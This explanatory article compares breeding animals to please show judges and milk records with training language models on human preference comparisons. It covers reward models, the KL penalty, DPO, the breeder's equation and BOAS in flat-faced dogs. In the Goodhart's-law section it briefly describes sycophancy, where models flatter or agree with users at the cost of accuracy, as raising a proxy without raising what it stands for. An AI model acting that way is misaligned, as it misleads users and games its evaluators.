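# Breeding animals to please human judges: the harms, the reforms and what they imply for training AI on human preferences

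## What do dog shows, livestock records and preference-based training have in common?

Selective breeding means choosing which animals become parents. Since the nineteenth century, many breeders have relied on formal evaluations to make that choice. Dog judges compare each dog with a written description, cattle judges score a cow's shape out of 100, and recording schemes measure how much milk she gives. The chosen traits often improved, but in many cases health, fertility or lifespan got worse at the same time.

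Developers of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, use a similar procedure. People compare pairs of answers, and training shifts the model toward the sort of answer they picked. A dog judge sees only part of what makes a good dog, a milk record covers only some of a cow's traits, and a person comparing two answers may be unable to check either. Yet these evaluations determine which kinds of animals and answers become more common. Both cases therefore raise the question of when pleasing an evaluator harms what the evaluator does not see.

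### Dog shows and stud books

The modern dog breed, a population with a uniform look and recorded ancestors, is a Victorian invention, although distinct types of dog are thousands of years old. *A new future for dog breeding* (Proschowsky, Arendt and colleagues, 2025) traces the modern breed to Britain, where the first documented dog show took place in Newcastle upon Tyne in 1859. The Kennel Club followed in 1873, and its main task at first was to combat fraud at shows by establishing each dog's identity and descent. The American Kennel Club dates from 1884. Most other national clubs belong to the Fédération Cynologique Internationale, an umbrella body founded in 1911.

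Every breed has a breed standard, a written description of how an ideal dog of that breed looks, moves and behaves. In the United States, the breed's national club writes the standard and the American Kennel Club approves it, according to the AKC's *Questions About Dog Shows*. In the international federation, the breed's country of origin writes it. Much of a standard concerns conformation, the animal's body shape and proportions, and the wording can be imprecise. The Bulldog's face should be "extremely short" under the American standard and "relatively short" under the British one, and neither phrase specifies a length.

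At a conformation show, the judge compares each dog with the standard for its breed. A Greyhound beats an Afghan Hound if it fits the Greyhound standard better than the Afghan fits its own. The show runs by elimination, from best of breed to best of group (hounds, terriers, toys and so on) to best in show. The American Kennel Club's *Guidelines for Judging Panel Construction and Scheduling of Conformation Dog Shows* base schedules on 25 entries an hour, or 2.4 minutes per dog, and normally allow one judge up to 175 dogs at a show.

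A dog show result is one person's opinion on one day, as the Westminster Kennel Club acknowledges in *Dog Shows*. *Battle of the Sexes in Best of Breed* (Wilson, Kasbarian and colleagues, 2018) lists the dog's showiness, the handler's skill and the judge's own taste among the things that may sway it. In its counts of toy and giant breeds at 18 shows in Sydney, males made up 48.4% of the dogs in the ring but won 62.8% of the best-of-breed titles. The counts cannot show whether this is because the standards unintentionally describe a male build, judges like bigger dogs, or breeders keep their best females at home.

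All this would matter little if a ribbon were only a ribbon. But shows exist to pick breeding stock. In the American Kennel Club's *How does a dog win a dog show*, the judge Elliott Weiss describes always asking himself which of the dogs he would use in a breeding program, and breeders have followed such verdicts. Ilska, Ryan and Tolhurst (2025), in *Modern pedigree dogs in the United Kingdom Kennel Club*, went through 11 million pedigree records and looked for dogs with a Studbook number, which a dog earns by winning a qualifying award at a show, a field trial or another official activity. In the average breed only 5.1% of dogs had one, yet 48.0% of litters had at least one such parent. (Pooling all litters, so that the big breeds dominate, brings the figure down to 28.2%.)

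Some males also breed far more than others. In the average breed, about 6% of the males born in 2015 ever sired a registered litter. One English Springer Spaniel sired 381 litters, totalling 2,286 puppies, while the median sire in that breed had one litter. *Trends in genetic diversity for all Kennel Club registered pedigree dog breeds* (Lewis, Abhayaratne and Blott, 2015) reports such popular sires in every breed with enough data.

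Show prizes influence dog breeding less than they used to. The share of litters with a prize-winning parent fell by 1.6% a year between 1990 and 2021, and among French Bulldogs it was 4.3% over the whole period. *Quantitative genetic analysis of respiratory function and related traits* (2026) reports that 94.7% of present-day French Bulldogs, 72.0% of Pugs and 59.6% of Bulldogs have no show-winning ancestor. So for some of the best-known flat-faced breeds, puppy buyers and the breeders who supply them are probably now more important evaluators than show judges.

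The stud book, the register of a breed's members, turns a fashion in sires into a lasting change. The Kennel Club's *What is a pedigree dog* defines a pedigree dog as one with two parents of the same breed, both on a recognized register. Early stud books admitted new founders that looked right. Clubs gradually ended this practice, and the Kennel Club closed its overall registry on 1 January 1971, but France keeps the books of many breeds open and a British rule lets in some dogs of unknown origin. Elsewhere, the requirement of two registered parents creates what *The challenges of pedigree dog health* (Farrell, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2015) calls the "breed barrier". A champion sire with a disease gene can spread it quickly through the breed, and no outside dogs come in to dilute it.

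### Cattle, judged and recorded

American judges at dairy cattle shows use the Purebred Dairy Cattle Association's *Dairy Cow Unified Scorecard* (2025), which dates from 1943 and has been revised five times. It divides 100 points among the parts of the ideal cow; the balance and texture of the udder, for example, count for 3. The ideal is called "True Type" and serves the same purpose as a breed standard for dogs.

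Mississippi State University Extension (2024) teaches young judges that udder support, feet and legs, and body size have a positive genetic link with a longer life in the herd and higher lifetime production. A judge who favors a firmly attached udder is therefore indirectly favoring cows that stay in the herd longer. How well this works depends on how strong the link is and whether it holds for the cows that win.

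The other way to rank cattle is to measure their milk. The United States began to centralize its herd records more than a century ago (Miles, Parker Gaddis and colleagues, 2025, *The role of a national evaluation system in promoting dairy sustainability*). Bulls give no milk, so breeders judge them by their daughters' milk. Japan began testing bulls this way in 1969, starting with 180 young bulls, according to *Development of genetic evaluation for milk production traits of Holsteins in Japan*. Government stations measured the daughters' yields of milk, fat and protein, and the selected bulls then fathered calves across the country by artificial insemination. In 1974 a second scheme began collecting monthly records from ordinary farms.

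A milk record depends much less on taste than a show placing does. It is also narrower, since it omits a cow's feet and fertility unless someone decides to record those too. Proschowsky and colleagues contrast the organization of livestock breeding, where a few large companies select on well-defined traits, with that of dog breeding, where many hobbyists each decide for themselves. A livestock company that wants a different animal can change its target, but a kennel club that rewrites a standard still depends on judges and breeders to follow it.

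### Training a language model on preferences

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large amount of human writing, errors included. This gives it knowledge but doesn't make it a good assistant. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception held by half of all people, which a model should know about but should not repeat in half of its answers on the subject. Preference-based training adjusts a model to produce answers preferred by people, or by a model that predicts their choices. Its classic form is reinforcement learning from human feedback.

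Developers usually begin by fine-tuning the model on examples of good answers. The tuned model then writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person, or in some versions another AI model, marks the better one. Much of the appeal is that the judge only has to compare the answers rather than score each one, and such comparisons are often easier to collect than answers written by experts.

From many such comparisons the developers fit a reward model, a network that takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, connects these numbers to people's choices. If answer A has reward r_A and answer B has reward r_B, then

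P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. Then exp(1 − 2) is about 0.37, and the probability that a person picks A is 1/1.37, or about 73%. This probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so scores of 12 and 11 would also give 73%, and equal scores give 50%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. If the person in this example picked B, which had a probability of only 27% under the current scores, the adjustment narrows the gap.

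Then the language model itself changes. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers do not let this run freely. They maximize

average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and β sets the price of moving. This problem has an exact ideal solution, in which each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β). With β at 1, an answer that scores one point more than another gains on it by a factor of about 2.7. With β at 0.1 the factor is about 22,000. A small β therefore means very hard selection.

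Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. First, the reward model is accurate only for answers roughly like those people compared, so its scores mean little once the language model has moved far from its starting point. Second, the penalty preserves variety, since without it the language model can collapse into giving the same high-scoring answer repeatedly.

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization, which needs no separate reward model. The method rearranges the equation for the ideal solution so that an answer's reward depends on how much more probable the answer is under the model in training than under the starting model. Developers put this implicit reward into the Bradley-Terry formula and train the language model directly on the comparisons, which raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones.

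### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A show placing, a milk record and a reward score are all proxies. A proxy is something that people select or reward in place of what they want, usually because the real thing is slow, expensive or impossible to measure. A judge can't tell in two minutes how long a dog will live, for example. Some proxy is unavoidable, and most are reasonable when people first adopt them.

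Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure tends to stop being a good measure when it becomes a target. The law covers failures that work differently and need different remedies.

A proxy may simply be noisy. One cow's record reflects her feed, her barn and her luck that year as well as her genes, so the top-ranked cow is there partly by luck, and her daughters' records will on average be worse than hers. More data largely solves this problem. The German Holstein bulls in *Single nucleotide polymorphism and haplotype effects associated with somatic cell score* had an average of 937 daughters each. Figures that combine that many daughters' records and correct for their surroundings are far more reliable than any single cow's record.

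More data does not help with a proxy that fails at extremes. A fairly short muzzle helps make a Bulldog recognizable, so a judge who looks for one will find typical Bulldogs. But the muzzles of many flat-faced dogs have kept getting shorter. Proschowsky and colleagues attribute this less to new wording in the breed standards than to drift in how breeders and judges interpret them. When muzzles become short enough, dogs can develop brachycephalic obstructive airway syndrome (BOAS), in which tissue blocks their airways. A judge who measured such a muzzle to the millimeter still wouldn't know whether the dog could breathe.

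People can also raise a proxy without raising what it stands for. Exhibitors at early dog shows dyed coats to cover faults and had ears and tails surgically "corrected". These changes made the dog look better to the judge, but its puppies did not inherit them. Sycophancy in language models, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests, looks like a similar problem.

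A dairy herd can go wrong even when the farmer really does want more milk, the records are accurate and nobody cheats. Yield rises as intended, but the cows may still become harder to get in calf, because the genes selected for higher yield also affect traits that nobody was recording.

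## How does choosing animals for one trait change traits nobody chose?

Breeders can partly predict the side effects of selection. They can use one formula to estimate how much a chosen trait will change in a generation, and another to estimate how much a second trait will change with it.

### The breeder's equation

A dog with a very short muzzle, like a cow with a top milk record, usually owes part of it to luck that its offspring do not inherit. The breeder's equation puts a number on this:

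R = h²S

The selection differential, S, is the trait's average among the animals chosen as parents minus its average in the whole population. The response, R, is the next generation's average minus the old one. The heritability, h², is the share of the trait's variation that is due to inherited gene effects that add up, called additive effects. If h² is 0, breeding from the best animals doesn't change the next generation's average, and if it is 1, the offspring on average match the chosen parents.

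S depends on how choosy the breeder is and how much the animals differ, so geneticists often write it as i × σ, where i is the selection intensity and σ is the trait's standard deviation, a measure of its spread. For a trait with a bell-shaped distribution, the geneticist Bruce Walsh's lecture notes *Short-Term Selection Response* (2023) give i as 0.80 for breeding from the top half, 1.40 for the top fifth and 2.06 for the top twentieth. If breeders are stricter with one sex, the two intensities are averaged, so using the top twentieth of males and the top half of females gives about 1.43, almost the same as using the top fifth of both. Dog breeding has a similar imbalance, since so few males ever sire a registered litter.

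Suppose that in a hypothetical dog breed, the craniofacial ratio (the length of the muzzle divided by the length of the rest of the head) has a mean of 0.25, a standard deviation of 0.05 and a heritability of 0.5. If breeders use only the shortest-faced fifth, the parents average 1.4 standard deviations, or 0.07, below the mean, at 0.18. With a heritability of 0.5, the puppies inherit half of that difference, so the breed's mean falls by 0.035 to 0.215 in one generation.

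### Correlated response

Suppose vets also give each dog a score for breathing trouble, which the breeders ignore. The change in this second trait is the correlated response:

CR = i · h_X · h_Y · r_G · σ_Y

X is the trait under selection, here a short face, and Y is the breathing score. The terms h_X and h_Y are the square roots of the two heritabilities, and σ_Y is the standard deviation of the score. The genetic correlation, r_G, measures how closely the inherited influences on the two traits vary together, on a scale from −1 to 1.

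Walsh (2023), in *Selection on Multiple Traits*, derives the formula from breeding values. An animal's breeding value for a trait is the sum of its genes' additive effects on that trait. Selection on X raises the average breeding value for X by i · h_X genetic standard deviations. A fraction r_G of this increase carries over to the breeding values for Y. Multiplying by h_Y · σ_Y, the genetic standard deviation of Y, converts the result to points on the score.

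If the breathing score has a heritability of 0.3 and a genetic correlation of 0.4 with short faces, breathing gets worse by 1.4 × 0.707 × 0.548 × 0.4, or about 0.22 standard deviations, in one generation. This happens although no breeder wanted it or looked at the score.

Choosing animals for one trait changes another trait in their offspring only if the two are genetically correlated. Suppose short-faced dogs breathed badly only because their owners overfed them. Breeders who picked short faces would also pick poor breathers, but the puppies would not inherit the breathing problems. Walsh gives the example of an unselected trait whose heritability is 0.3 and whose average is 5 units higher among the chosen parents. That trait could rise, fall or stay the same in the offspring, depending on its genetic correlation with the selected trait. Multiplying 5 by 0.3 to predict a rise of 1.5 units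 can therefore give the wrong answer.

Some of the invented numbers are close to real ones. British vets grade a dog's breathing from 0 to 3 before and after exercise, and *Quantitative genetic analysis of respiratory function and related traits* estimates the heritability of this grade at 0.21 in Bulldogs, 0.28 in Pugs and 0.45 in French Bulldogs. *Evaluation of brachycephalic obstructive airway syndrome breeding test results in Finland* (2024) gives somewhat higher estimates, from 0.39 to 0.58. But the 0.4 in the example is a guess, because nobody had published a genetic correlation between the craniofacial ratio and BOAS, the airway disease of flat-faced dogs, when the British analysis appeared in May 2026.

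In the British analysis, the genetic correlation between narrow nostrils and a bad breathing grade is 0.59 in French Bulldogs. With the published values, the formula predicts that breeding from the fifth of dogs with the most open nostrils would improve the breathing grade by about a third of a standard deviation per generation, so a correlated response can also be a benefit. In Pugs the estimated correlation is only 0.09, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the same policy would do almost nothing for their breathing.

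### Why the straight line fails

Repeating the hypothetical selection four times would lower the mean ratio to 0.11, the average for real Pugs in one British sample. Four more rounds would lower it to −0.03, but a muzzle can't have negative length, so the formula must stop holding before then.

One reason is that selection reduces the variation it depends on. Parents taken from one end of the range resemble each other more than dogs in general do, so their offspring vary less, and both h² and S shrink. Over a longer period, selection also changes how common the gene variants are. Walsh (2016) warns in *Univariate and Multivariate Selection* that once these frequencies have changed enough, the variances measured at the start have essentially no predictive power. Flat-faced breeds seem to have reached that stage for some genes. A variant of the gene SMOC2 accounts for 36% of the variation in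 dogs' face length, but nearly every dog in the most extreme breeds already has it, along with short-face variants of other genes, so breeders of those dogs have little left to select.

The side effect also need not be proportional to the change in the chosen trait. Shortening a muzzle by a tenth may do no harm if the muzzle is long, but may close an airway if it is already very short. Genetic correlations between traits can also change as genetic variants spread or stop being inherited together.

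The equation also assumes that the breeder's choice decides which animals reproduce. *The ‘algebra of evolution’*, a study of wild birds, notes that this is far more plausible for artificial selection than for natural selection. Dog breeding is somewhere in between, since a dog may also have puppies because it lives nearby or has a pleasant temperament.

### Five routes to harm

Different biological mechanisms can produce the same genetic correlation. Harm can also build up without a genetic correlation if nobody selects for health or if breeders mate close relatives.

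In the simplest case, the chosen trait physically affects other parts of the body. In a flat-faced dog the bones of the face are short, but the soft tissue inside has not shrunk to match. *Breeding French bulldogs so that they breathe well* (Ravn-Mølby, Sindahl and colleagues, 2019) describes excess tissue obstructing the nose, throat and larynx. Farrell and colleagues also describe pinched nostrils and a soft palate that extends too far back, and in bad cases the larynx collapses. The eye sockets are shallow too, which exposes the eyes to injury. Any gene that shortens the skull enough will crowd the tissue inside it, even if the gene has no direct effect on that tissue.

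Muzzle length is a poor guide to which Pug will breathe badly. *Impact of Facial Conformation on Canine Health* (Packer, Hendricks and colleagues, 2015) noted that evidence quantifying the link between short skulls and BOAS was lacking. Later work found that craniofacial ratio predicts the disease poorly within flat-faced breeds. In 2026 the University of Cambridge reported that body weight, nostril narrowing and craniofacial ratio together explained only 20% of the variation. When every dog in a breed has a very short muzzle, the small remaining differences cannot explain much, even if the short muzzle put the whole breed at risk.

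A single gene can also have two effects. Rhodesian Ridgebacks have a strip of hair along the back that grows the wrong way, and the American Kennel Club will not register one without it. The ridge comes from a duplicated stretch of about 133,000 DNA letters on chromosome 18 (Waldo and Diaz, 2015, *Development and validation of a diagnostic test for Ridge allele copy number*). One copy of the duplication produces the same ridge as two, but two copies appear to raise the risk of dermoid sinus, a channel between the skin and the spinal cord that can become infected and kill the dog. In earlier work, ten of twelve dogs with dermoid sinus had two copies.

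The registration rule encourages breeders to produce dogs with two copies. If both parents have one copy, on average a quarter of their puppies have no ridge and a quarter have two copies. A breeder who mates two ridged dogs can rule out ridgeless puppies only if at least one parent has two copies, and then on average half the litter or more will have two. Mating a two-copy dog with a ridgeless one would avoid both problems, because every puppy would have one copy. But the American Kennel Club requires both parents to be registered, so it would not register those puppies.

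This textbook case is now less certain. *Surgical Treatment of Type IV Spinal Dermoid Sinus in a Shiba Inu* (Takahashi, Kimura and colleagues, 2022) cites newer research on Ridgebacks which concluded that the duplication is not the same as the suspected dermoid sinus locus. Dermoid sinus also occurs in ridgeless breeds, including Yorkshire Terriers and Golden Retrievers. The ridge may therefore raise the risk through a separate gene near the duplication, or in some way nobody has worked out yet.

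Dalmatians are the usual example of selection for one gene carrying along its neighbor. Genes close together on a chromosome tend to be inherited together, so selecting one also selects those beside it. Breeders wanted large, distinct spots, and a gene that modifies spot size appears to lie close to a gene called SLC2A9, according to *Frequency of five disease-causing genetic mutations in a large mixed-breed dog population* (Zierath, Hughes and colleagues, 2017). A fault in SLC2A9 raises uric acid in the blood and urine and makes bladder and kidney stones more likely. A dog that went down with the English warship Mary Rose in 1545 already had one faulty copy. Among some 34,000 mixed-breed dogs, 2.4% of the copies of the gene were faulty. In purebred Dalmatians every copy is faulty, except where breeders have crossed in another breed and then bred back to Dalmatians.

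Chromosomes exchange pieces when sperm and eggs form, which can separate neighboring genes. A Dalmatian could therefore, in principle, have both good spots and normal uric acid. But that requires a working copy of SLC2A9, and the closed breed had none left.

Weak selection on health also does damage, but less noticeably. In the invented example, breeding only from the better-breathing half of the dogs would by itself lower the trouble score by 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.24 standard deviations, slightly more than selection for short faces adds. So moderate selection for breathing could roughly cancel the harm. But a breeder who wants dogs in both the shortest-faced fifth and the better-breathing half has only about a tenth of the breed to choose from. Livestock breeders manage such trade-offs by ranking animals on a selection index, a weighted sum of several traits.

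Real selection on breathing has been much weaker. Among British Bulldogs that had taken the exercise test, the dogs used for breeding had an average grade of 0.82, against 1.00 for the rest. Owners bred from about half the tested dogs, so S is only about 0.09 of a grade. With a heritability of 0.21, the breeder's equation gives an improvement of roughly 0.02 of a grade per generation. At that rate, improving by one full grade would take more than fifty generations. Even this slow improvement applies only to the tested dogs, which make up less than 2% of the breed.

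The British breed standard for the French Bulldog has specified "well-opened nostrils" since the early 1990s, yet only 6% of the French Bulldogs examined had open nostrils. Nostril narrowing has a heritability of about 0.39 in the breed, so breeders could have reduced it, but they mostly didn't select for open nostrils.

Veterinary help can remove what little natural selection remains. A female whose puppies' heads were too big for her pelvis would once have left few descendants. Farrell and colleagues report that up to 94% of Bulldog births need a Caesarean section. The operation saves the mother and the litter, but it also means large heads no longer reduce the number of puppies a dog leaves.

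Inbreeding through popular sires can do harm whatever trait made the sire popular. Many inherited diseases are recessive, so a dog falls ill only if it inherits a faulty copy of the gene from both parents. A champion with one faulty copy is healthy, and about half his puppies are healthy carriers. The English Springer Spaniel with 2,286 registered puppies would have fathered more than a thousand carriers of any such fault he had. If two of his offspring by different non-carrier mothers mate, the chance that both are carriers is one in four, and each puppy of two carriers has a one in four chance of being ill, so the overall risk to each puppy is one in 16. By comparison, in a large, randomly mating population where 1% of the gene copies were faulty, one puppy in 10,000 would be ill.

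Breeds with few founders have the same problem from the start. The modern Kooikerhondje, a Dutch gundog re-established from 1942, reportedly descends from nine females and six males. About a quarter of the dogs have kneecaps that slip out of place.

More than 75% of the inherited disorders known in pedigree dogs have no direct connection with a breed standard, and Farrell and colleagues attribute these to the way breeds were founded, small populations, popular sires and inbreeding. This is a count of disorders, not of sick dogs, so it doesn't show whether breed standards or these other causes lead to more suffering. Two studies that Farrell and colleagues review found that a breed's current inbreeding or lost diversity was a poor predictor of how much inherited disease it had. This may be because most of the harmful variants became common before the stud books opened, because earlier inbreeding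 weeded some out, or because owners of high-risk breeds test more carefully.

### Why "short" has no stopping point

None of these routes explains why breeders would keep shortening the muzzle once it is short enough. They do so partly because the desired trait is described with a vague word and the animals are ranked against each other.

In the invented breed, a dog with a ratio of 0.18 begins with a shorter face than 92% of the others, and a judge who wants a short face will favor it. Two generations later, the breed's mean is 0.18 and the same dog would be average. After four generations, if the spread stays the same, 92% of the breed would have shorter faces than this dog, and it would lose for having too long a muzzle. The wording of the standard has not changed, but judges have in practice come to treat "short" as "shorter than the other dogs here", and some dog in every generation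 will fit that description.

If the standard instead set a target ratio of 0.25, dogs at 0.20 and 0.30 would be equally wrong. Once the breed's mean reached 0.25, the chosen parents would have the same average as the whole breed, so S and R would both be zero. Natural selection sometimes works this way. In duck egg data from 1943 that Walsh works through, the eggs that hatched had almost the same average weight as all the eggs laid, but their variance was lower (43.9 against 52.7) because eggs of extreme weight hatched less often.

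Breed standards mix open-ended wording with wording that sets limits. The St. Bernard standard printed in Showsight's *Saint Bernard Breed Magazine* specifies a "massive" skull and "very strongly developed" cheekbones, with no upper limit on either. The same passage limits the back of the skull to being "only moderately developed" and sets the brow ridge at nearly a right angle to the long axis of the head, so a judge can tell when a dog has gone past that angle.

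A judge may have an ideal dog in mind and mark down one whose features are more extreme, so we need measurements to tell whether ranking produces endless exaggeration.

### Evidence from old skulls

St. Bernards provide the best evidence that breeding for a preferred look can change the shape of the skull. The dogs at the St. Bernard hospice in Switzerland were medium-sized, fairly light and varied in appearance. In the late nineteenth century, breeders began to favor heavier dogs with shorter snouts. In *The pace of morphological change*, Drake and Klingenberg (2008) compared the shapes of purebred skulls spanning nearly 120 years. The skulls became broader, and the palate and upper jaw tilted relative to the rest of the skull, as the breed standard favored. The trend looked linear over the whole period and showed no sign of stopping. Skull size had no consistent trend, so the change in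 shape was not a by-product of bigger dogs.

Geiger and Sánchez-Villagra (2018), in *Similar rates of morphological evolution in domesticated and wild pigs and dogs*, measured 72 St. Bernard skulls from 1885 to 2012. Three of the eight measurements changed significantly: the palate became broader, the skull became higher, and the snout tilted upward. The year of death explained about a quarter of the variation in the tilt and less in the other two. The results support the earlier finding, but they aren't a fully independent test because earlier researchers had used some of the same skulls.

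The change was also slow. The tilt moved by 0.016 standard deviations per generation, or about 1.7 over the whole period. In the invented example, the muzzle shrinks by 0.7 standard deviations in one generation, more than forty times as fast. The study counts a generation as 14.7 months, the age of sexual maturity plus the length of pregnancy. Even if real generations were three times as long, the rate would stay below 0.05. Breeders presumably selected St. Bernards for many traits at once, and only weakly for the angle of the snout. Change can be much faster when people select on a numerical measure. The racing times of Swedish trotting horses improved by 0.37 standard deviations per generation over 18 years, though better training and tracks may account for part of that.

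Geiger and Sánchez-Villagra also expected change in Newfoundlands and in bull terriers, which are known for their egg-shaped heads, but they found no significant change in either breed. For bull terriers this is weak evidence of stability, because the sample had only 17 skulls. Their snouts turned downward by 0.026 standard deviations per generation, faster than the St. Bernards' snouts tilted upward, and the researchers call the trend clearly discernible. With so few skulls and so much variation, it could still be chance. Farrell and colleagues discuss photographs of past champions that also suggest the bull terrier's nose has turned further down.

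There were only eight Newfoundland skulls, and straight-line caliper measurements are poor at detecting a domed forehead, the feature in question. There may also have been little doming to detect. Breeders in England had selected for domed skulls, but these eight dogs came from Switzerland, where the preferred look was more natural. If that is the explanation, the breed changed in England and stayed much the same in Switzerland because judges and breeders in the two countries liked different looks.

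## How much harm has breeding for appearance done to dogs?

To find out whether a changed skull shape harms dogs, researchers have tested their breathing, counted their illnesses and compared their ages at death. Most of this work concerns flat-faced breeds, which are now very common. *‘Teleonomes in Tatters’* (McGreevy, Mellor and colleagues, 2026), a review that argues for reform, cites records of more than two million British dogs from 2019. Of these dogs, 17.6% belonged to a breed with a shortened skull, and in 53.9% of those the shortening was severe, which is nearly one in ten of all the dogs.

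### What BOAS does to a dog

The tissue that crowds a flat-faced dog's airway includes the turbinates, scroll-shaped structures in the nose that help cool the dog. They keep growing after the surrounding bones have stopped, until they touch each other and obstruct airflow. The tongue and tonsils are also large for the space. The dog has to suck harder to breathe in, and over time the suction can make the larynx collapse, which narrows the airway further.

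A dog with BOAS snores, snorts and gets out of breath on walks or at play. Dogs cool themselves by panting, and they inhale mostly through the nose even when panting, so a dog with a blocked nose overheats easily and may die of heat stroke. BOAS also disrupts sleep, and Bulldogs can repeatedly stop breathing during the night. Packer and colleagues write that any excitement, pleasant or unpleasant, can bring on severe distress, and that the worst-affected dogs do little all day except breathe. The signs are often severe by the age of one and last for life.

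The suction also affects the gut, causing dogs to gag, regurgitate and vomit. *Conformational risk factors of brachycephalic obstructive airway syndrome (BOAS)* (Liu, Troconis and colleagues, 2017) found that about 15% of the French Bulldogs with the worst breathing grade were underweight, and that all of the underweight dogs regurgitated frequently.

### How the risk rises as the muzzle shortens

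Packer and colleagues ran two studies to measure how the risk of BOAS depends on the craniofacial ratio. The first covered 700 dogs of 97 breeds that came to the Royal Veterinary College's referral hospital for any reason. The researchers measured each head with a soft tape. Vets had diagnosed BOAS in 35 of the dogs, partly by examining the airway under anesthetic. Anesthetizing every other dog for this would have been unethical, and owners often think the signs are normal. So the researchers also counted as cases another 35 dogs that had narrow nostrils and a high score on a questionnaire about their breathing.

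More than 80% of the dogs whose muzzle was less than a tenth as long as the rest of the head (a ratio below 0.1) had BOAS. No dog with a ratio of 0.5 or more had it. The highest ratio in an affected dog was 0.49, in a Staffordshire Bull Terrier.

The second study covered 154 dogs with ratios below 0.5, most of them from breeders. A vet watched and listened to each dog before and after a five-minute walk, and judged that 59 (38%) had BOAS. The two studies gave almost the same risk curve. For a dog of no particular breed with a 20-centimeter neck, the estimated probability of BOAS at a ratio of 0.1 was 69% in the first study and 68% in the second. At a ratio of 0.2, it was 31% in the first and 32% in the second.

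By these figures, each 0.1 increase in the ratio cuts the odds of BOAS about fivefold. If that trend continues, the probability is about 8% at a ratio of 0.3 and 2% at 0.4. Shortening the muzzle enough to lower the ratio from 0.4 to 0.3 would then add six or seven percentage points of risk, while going from 0.2 to 0.1 would add 38. Early breeders could therefore have shortened faces for some time without seeing much harm.

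The limit of 0.5 is less certain than the steep rise below 0.2. It depends on a single Staffordshire Bull Terrier, and the second study could not test it because it enrolled no dogs with ratios above 0.5. The first study could also have missed dogs with open nostrils but a blocked throat. A very flat face did not always mean disease, since 47 dogs across the two studies seemed healthy despite ratios below 0.2.

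### Why muzzle length is a poor guide within a breed

Packer and colleagues had only a few dogs from many of their breeds. Tomlinson, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A cross-sectional study into the prevalence and conformational risk factors of BOAS*, tested 898 dogs from 14 breeds, leaving out the Pug, Bulldog and French Bulldog because earlier work had covered them. They listened to each dog's throat before and after three minutes of brisk running, then graded the dog from 0 to 3. A dog at grade 0 makes no abnormal noise and has no trouble breathing. At grade 1 the noise is audible only through a stethoscope, at grade 2 anyone nearby can hear it, and at grade 3 the dog is in distress or cannot exercise. Vets regard only grades 2 and 3 as clinically significant.

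| Breed | Share of dogs at grade 0 |
|---|---|
| Pekingese | 10.9% |
| Japanese Chin | 17.4% |
| King Charles Spaniel | 39.8% |
| Griffon Bruxellois, Boston Terrier, Dogue de Bordeaux, Shih Tzu | 25–50% |
| Staffordshire Bull Terrier, Cavalier King Charles Spaniel, Chihuahua, Boxer, Affenpinscher, Pomeranian | more than 50% |
| Maltese | 31 of 32 dogs |

In an earlier sample, the shares were 7% for Pugs, 10% for French Bulldogs and 10.9% for Bulldogs. Owners volunteered their dogs for these tests, many at shows or health-testing days, so the results may not represent all pets.

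Dogs with short muzzles, narrow nostrils or excess weight tended to have worse grades. Overweight dogs had 1.8 times the odds of a grade above 0, and dogs with moderately narrowed nostrils had 4.2 times the odds of dogs with open ones. Muzzle length alone explained about 16% of the variation in whether a dog was at grade 0, and adding the other two factors raised this only to 20%. A breeder who knew all three would still misjudge many dogs, since the model that used them correctly identified 79% of the dogs at grade 0 but only 60% of the others.

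Muzzle length did not distinguish healthy dogs from the rest in the four breeds with an average ratio below 0.1. One of these breeds, the King Charles Spaniel, has an average ratio of 0.05. Packer's curve predicts BOAS in nearly all dogs at that ratio, yet 40% of the spaniels had no detectable problem. In Boxers, Chihuahuas, Boston Terriers and Pomeranians, healthy dogs did have longer muzzles on average.

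Liu and colleagues had already found much the same in 604 Pugs, French Bulldogs and Bulldogs. The craniofacial ratio did not differ significantly between Pugs with and without clinically significant BOAS. In French Bulldogs it did, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for nostrils, neck size and other factors. Even among the quarter of dogs with the highest ratios, above 0.19, 46% had clinically significant BOAS. Nostrils were a better guide, as only 25% of dogs with open or mildly narrowed nostrils had clinically significant BOAS, against 70% of those with narrower ones.

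Part of the problem is how the ratio of muzzle length to the length of the rest of the head is measured. The average Pug's muzzle in this study was 1.16 centimeters long, so an error of two millimeters changes the ratio by about a sixth. When two trained people measured the same Pug, their ratios differed by 19% on average, and for French Bulldogs by over 22%. The muzzle is also the wrong place to measure. In a very flat face, the part in front of the eyes contains little more than the nostrils, while the turbinates and soft palate lie further back, in what is counted as the rest of the head.

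These findings are compatible with Packer's, because Packer and colleagues compared dogs ranging from Pugs to Labradors, whereas Liu and colleagues compared Pugs with other Pugs. Tomlinson's sample contained no long-muzzled breeds, so the 20% figure doesn't estimate how much BOAS would disappear if dogs had normal faces. The results do suggest that a breeder choosing between two Pugs should test their breathing rather than measure their faces. The four French Bulldogs in Liu's sample with ratios above 0.3 were all at grade 0. That is too few dogs to prove much, but it fits the idea that a larger change in shape would help where a small one does not.

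### How much shorter are their lives?

In *Life tables of annual life expectancy and mortality for companion dogs*, Teng, Brodbelt and colleagues (2022) used VetCompass, a database of British veterinary records run by the Royal Veterinary College, to find the ages of 30,563 dogs that died between January 2016 and July 2020. The average age at death was 11.23 years for all dogs and 12.72 for Jack Russell Terriers, but 7.65 for Pugs, 7.39 for Bulldogs and only 4.53 for French Bulldogs.

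The last figure is almost certainly too low. Teng and colleagues explain that they counted only dogs that had died, and few French Bulldogs had been born early enough to reach old age. The Kennel Club registered 2,771 of them in 2011 and 39,266 in 2020. According to *Demography and disorders of the French Bulldog population under primary veterinary care*, the median age of French Bulldogs in VetCompass in 2013 was 1.3 years.

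An invented breed shows how large the error can be. Half its dogs die at 2 and half at 12, so its true average lifespan is 7 years. Breeders produced 100 puppies twelve years ago, but the breed became fashionable and they produced 1,000 two years ago. This year 500 dogs die at 2 and 50 die at 12. Their average age at death is 2.9 years, although the breed is as healthy as before.

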